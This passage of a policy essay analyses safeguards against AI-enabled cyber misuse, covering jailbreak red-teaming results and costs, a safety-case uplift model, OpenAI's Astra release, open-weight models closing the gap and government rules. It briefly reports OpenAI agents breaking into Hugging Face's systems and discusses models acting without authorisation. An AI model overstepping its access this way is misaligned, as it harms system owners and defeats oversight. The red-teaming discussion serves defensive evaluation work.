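The drop in biology, from ten universal jailbreaks to none, may overstate the improvement. The grader missed so many real successes in biology that even a very effective jailbreak would have scored close to the 75% threshold, so a modest improvement in the safeguards could have pushed all ten below it. The ten may also have been variations on one idea, which a single fix could stop. For readers to tell a small improvement from a large one, FAR.AI would need to publish how the success rates changed as well as how many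 jailbreaks crossed the threshold.

The test conditions weren't entirely equal either. Grok 4.5's answers could run to 30,000 tokens, but Grok 4.3's only to 8,192. FAR.AI estimates that the lower limit may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of answers, so it can't explain much of the difference in results. FAR.AI also ran the first screening of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a lower reasoning setting than it used for Grok and Gemini. Models generally resist jailbreaks better when they reason for longer, so the lower setting put the two best-performing models at a disadvantage, which makes their lead more convincing.

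### Work towards a common standard

AI companies and testers don't yet agree on what counts as a serious failure. OpenAI says outside testers found no cyber jailbreak of Astra that met its own criteria. Anthropic says it has no evidence of a jailbreak of Fable 5.1 that is critical on its draft severity scale. FAR.AI found no jailbreak of Fable 5 or Sol that passed its 75% threshold. Because these results use different standards, comparing them can't show which system has stronger safeguards.

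A shared severity scale for jailbreaks would help testers compare safeguards. OpenAI has said it is working with industry partners on one, and in November Ferreira reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed one. Such a scale rates individual jailbreaks, so it wouldn't rank safeguards by itself, but it could give every red team the same goal. Testers could then report how long they took to find a jailbreak rated high or worse, and "none found" would mean the same thing for each company.

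Governments have published less. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but hadn't released it by September. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a framework for evaluating capabilities, so it may not cover the strength of safeguards. An American policy proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), calls for NIST, the national laboratories and the security agencies to define hazard levels for AI, including for cyberattacks, and the safeguards that each level requires. This would tell companies how much protection they need, but someone would still have to design a test that shows whether they have it.

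Private testers are closer to having such a test. Gray Swan has measured safeguards against chemical and biological misuse on 54 models, so companies can be compared on the same private test items. A cyber version would be harder to build because it would also have to measure how much legitimate security work each model blocks. Otherwise, a company could rank first with a model that refuses to discuss security at all.

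## From test results to a decision to release

A company can't decide whether to release a model from a ranking of safeguards alone, even a perfect one, because the strongest safeguard on the market might still let through too much harm. The company also has to estimate how much harm would remain and decide whether that is acceptable. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could do this. AISI, where three of the six authors work, introduced this worked example in May 2025.

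### From red-team hours to expected harm

The imaginary developer starts by setting a limit on the expected harm its model may add each year, measured for example in deaths or dollars. It also decides which attackers to consider, in this case novices with less than $30,000 to spend. The method is meant to be general, but many of the details come from biology, where the worry is a novice making a dangerous pathogen.

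Experts write a set of harmful requests that someone misusing the model would make, and red-teamers try to get the model to fulfil them. The developer tracks how many requests each tester gets the model to fulfil over time, with partial credit for partly helpful answers. Banning testers would interrupt their search, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second red team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get past the identity checks on new accounts.

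The developer then needs to know how many attackers that much effort would put off. Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model, which rests on a simple product:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × average chance of success × damage per success

An attacker's chance of success depends on how long they keep trying. Experts estimate how long attackers are willing to spend and how their chances grow with time, both without the AI model and with an unprotected version of it. In the uplift model, an attacker facing safeguards takes the same steps but needs more time. If an attack needs 150 requests and the attacker can use five answers a day, it takes 30 days with an unprotected model. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another 60 days, the attack takes 90 days.

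Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 novices a year attempt this attack and that anyone who keeps going long enough succeeds. Thirty would persist for the 30 days it takes with the unprotected model, eight for the 90 days it takes with the safeguarded model, and two for the 200 days it takes without the model. Releasing the model unprotected would therefore add 28 successful attacks a year, while releasing it with safeguards would add six. At $1 million of damage per attack, the safeguarded model adds $6 million of expected harm a year, which the developer compares with its limit.

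A new jailbreak could suddenly make that estimate far too low. The developer therefore keeps its red team working after release and lets it look for jailbreaks on social media and black markets, as attackers would. If the estimated risk is heading for the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden universal jailbreak that made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, risk took three months to pass the limit, since a novice may need months to carry out the attack even with the model's full help.

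### Why cyber attackers strain the argument

There are many ways to attack a computer network, so any list of harmful requests will probably leave some out. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or especially close to harmless work. An attacker who can't get help with those probably can't get help with anything worse. In cybersecurity, however, developers often permit the tasks closest to harmless work. Testers would need requests that the policy bans but that look almost the same as permitted ones, and few policies are precise enough to separate the two.

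The argument also requires red-teamers who are more competent, on average, than the attackers and at least as well resourced. This is easy to arrange if the attackers are novices, but much harder if they include ransomware gangs and intelligence services. Even the novice in the safety case might have enough money for a serious attempt. FAR.AI's lower bound for the cost of a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol was $14,200, less than half of that novice's maximum budget. Criminals can also buy stolen accounts, which a red team can't legally do, so the developer has to rely on experts to judge how much time the stolen accounts save criminals.

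People who expect to be paid usually persist longer. Suppose 80 of 100 professional attackers would spend at least 30 days on the attack above, 60 would spend at least 90 and 30 would spend at least 200. The unprotected model would then add 50 successful attacks, and the safeguarded model would add 30. The safeguards would therefore prevent only 40% of the extra attacks by professionals, compared with 79% for novices.

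The uplift model treats the number of attempts as fixed and each attempt as independent, but neither assumption is likely to hold for cybercrime. As break-ins get easier, more people will attempt them. One group can also sell its jailbreak to others, so that only the first group has to spend 60 days getting past the safeguards. The imaginary developer tries to prevent such sales by buying jailbreaks on the black market when they cost less than a novice might pay, but a ransomware gang could outbid it.

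Speed makes the biggest difference. Clymer and colleagues assume that nobody succeeds in under two weeks. With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to take over AISI's simulated Zero Energy network. At that pace, one agent working around the clock could take over about 46 such networks in the month the developer has to respond. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a developer probably couldn't update its safeguards in time to stop fast attacks, and leave the problem open.

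A response plan for cyber misuse therefore has to work within hours. OpenAI has a 24-hour rapid-response programme, and Anthropic said in June that it was creating a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. But Anthropic needed about two weeks to train a classifier against the Amazon jailbreak. Within an hour, a company can do little more than switch off the affected ability or the whole model. A convincing plan would specify what evidence would lead to such a shutdown and who could order it, but neither company's announcement includes these details.

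Two of the paper's other premises have become weaker since 2025. Clymer and colleagues considered it implausible that rare misbehaviour by the assistant would undermine the tests, partly because it couldn't cause large-scale harm on its own. A model that can take over a company network on its own might cause such harm. They also assumed that no outsider was likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. An intelligence service might well be motivated and able to steal a model that can find zero-day exploits, which would remove every safeguard at once.

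Cybersecurity makes some of the estimates easier. Break-ins happen constantly, so experts can use records to estimate the number of attempts and the damage, which they can't do for engineered pandemics. Defenders can also reduce the harm directly, for example by hardening critical infrastructure, as Clymer and colleagues mention. This would lower an attacker's chance of success or the damage from a successful attack, and the uplift model can include both effects.

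The form of the argument seems right for cyber misuse, but a developer would need separate estimates for novices, criminal groups and states, and a far shorter response time. The results would still be rough. Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Choosing a cautious value for every parameter wouldn't fully solve this, because the developer might keep raising false alarms.

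### OpenAI's decision to release Astra

OpenAI concluded on 6 August 2026 that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, and it put the model on general release four weeks later. In between, it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. It had also paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and it didn't restart one large training run for future versions until 28 August.

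On 1 September, OpenAI said it believed that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for the model to be released. It considered both misuse by customers and unauthorised actions by the model itself. For misuse, it required the safeguards to "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets.

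That requirement clearly states which abilities to withhold, so it would make a good starting point for a safety case. But the announcement doesn't quantify "sufficiently", so there is no limit to compare the remaining risk with. It also gives no estimate of how many attackers would try, how much effort they would need or how much damage they would do.

Much of the evidence OpenAI did publish compares Astra with earlier models. Astra is very probably harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, but more dangerous if someone succeeds. Taken at face value, OpenAI's refusal rates mean that 8.5% of jailbreak attempts get past Astra's own refusals, compared with 41% for Sol, a 4.8-fold reduction. If a successful jailbreak of Astra does more than 4.8 times as much harm as one of Sol, the total risk from those attempts goes up even though the safeguards have improved. The reduction may be much larger once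 the classifiers are included, but the difference in harm could be large too, since Astra, unlike Sol, can take over Zero Energy.

Outsiders can check parts of OpenAI's case. AISI and Irregular have tested Astra's abilities, and anyone with an account can see what the model refuses. But OpenAI's account of its red-team tests omits the hours and the criteria, and the public doesn't know how quickly its monitoring would catch a determined attacker. OpenAI believes, based on its own retrospective testing, that the production safeguards it had in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident.

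OpenAI promised in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) to work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities. The promise did not cover the model's safeguards. A government test of the safeguards would have given the public better evidence of whether the release was safe, because OpenAI had already conceded that the capabilities were dangerous.

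The release may well have been the right decision, given how tightly OpenAI limited advanced cyber work at first. But the public mostly has to trust the company's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Attackers who go elsewhere

If Astra refuses an attacker's request, the attacker can try another company's model. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI warn that malicious users could "shop around", since some models are far easier to jailbreak than others. Open-weight models are an even easier alternative.

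How much this weakens the case for safeguards depends on how good the alternatives are. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models lagged the frontier by four to seven months. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks and the seven-month figure from simulated networks. AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, since it didn't try to maximize their performance. The open models also cost less to run. A full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

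Two newer estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, used an index of cyber tests compiled by the research group Epoch AI. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had "broadly held". Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Closed model or level it matched | Lag |
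|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, July, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, July, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October, index of cyber tests | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models at the time | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December, simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months to the release of the weights |

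The December result is striking because Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to vetted users. As recently as July, CAISI (2026) and AISI had jointly found that Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, performed significantly worse than the newest closed models on cyber tests.

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on a small company network called Doing Life, Kimi completed the attack in three of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. With so few attempts, the true success rate on the first network could be from 7% to 65% for Kimi and from 3% to 56% for Mythos 5, so "comparable" is a loose description. The networks also had no human defenders.

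The lag also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 as comparable to or somewhat stronger than Mythos Preview, which selected users could access in April. If Kimi K3.1 Pro also matches Mythos Preview, its weights came out about seven months after the first closed model of similar ability, rather than five.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot tried to limit the danger by cutting hacking data before releasing the weights. This is one of the few safeguards that can survive an open release, because users can't simply switch it off. Kimi evidently still had a lot of hacking ability, however. It refused none of AISI's tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

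Substitution also exposes a weakness in the safety case, because the uplift model counts only the harm that a release adds to what attackers could do anyway. Suppose that in the earlier example, attackers without the developer's model could use a new open model to finish an attack in 90 days instead of 200. Eight novices a year would then succeed instead of two, but the developer's safeguarded model would add no successful attacks. A company could therefore find it easier to stay under its limit each year while the total harm from AI kept rising.

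### What a few months are worth

Even so, safeguards can give defenders time, and AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could take over Zero Energy, so Astra's most advanced abilities don't yet seem to be freely available. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open model should match Astra between January and April 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

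This suggests a more achievable standard for release than preventing misuse indefinitely. Astra's safeguards need to hold until attackers can get similar help from an open model, after which the safeguards provide much less protection. Defenders would lose most of that time if a jailbreak were found in the first month, but might lose very little if it were found in the seventh.

The delay only helps if defenders use it to get fixes to users as well as to find flaws. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October study in which GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users hadn't yet received them. A software maker that finds flaws with a restricted model therefore has to get updates to users quickly, or attackers may use the fixes to locate the flaws.

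The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a disagreement about who gains more from open models. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, also quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. On that view, a five-month delay helps a browser maker a great deal but a hospital much less.

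### What governments ask for

In the United States, early government access to new models is officially voluntary. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks to decide which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

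The order bars using its section on frontier models to create a mandatory licensing system. Ten days later, however, the government used export controls to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so companies have reason to take its voluntary requests seriously. The benchmarks concern what a model can do. The order doesn't require developers to show that their safeguards work, and it doesn't specify how strong those safeguards should be.

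The government still hadn't published the resulting framework by mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system and asks which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters for safeguard testing because AISI is part of a foreign government. The Next Web reported that the framework didn't appear to cover open models. If that is still true, the framework leaves out the models whose safeguards nobody can repair after release.

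Anthropic has promised more than the order asks for. When the export controls ended, it committed to letting the government test its most advanced models and their safeguards before a broad release. It also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, share the new safeguards it builds in response, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It offered to help develop a voluntary industry standard, though it eventually wants binding rules. These promises could close much of the gap in the order if Anthropic keeps them, but they apply to only one company.

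The European Union's AI Act is binding on any company that puts general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It requires developers of models that pose systemic risks to identify and reduce those risks. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that relatively little of the Act itself addresses deliberate misuse of AI agents. The code of practice that explains how to comply requires extensive measures against misuse, but signing it is voluntary. In June 2026 the EU postponed separate obligations for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

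California and New York also passed laws on advanced AI in 2025. As signed, California's law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and New York's has similar requirements. Neither law sets a minimum level of jailbreak resistance for models. The federal government may challenge state laws. The June order builds on a December 2025 order about overriding state AI laws, according to *New executive order signals evolving federal approach to AI*, a client note from the law firm Lathrop GPM.
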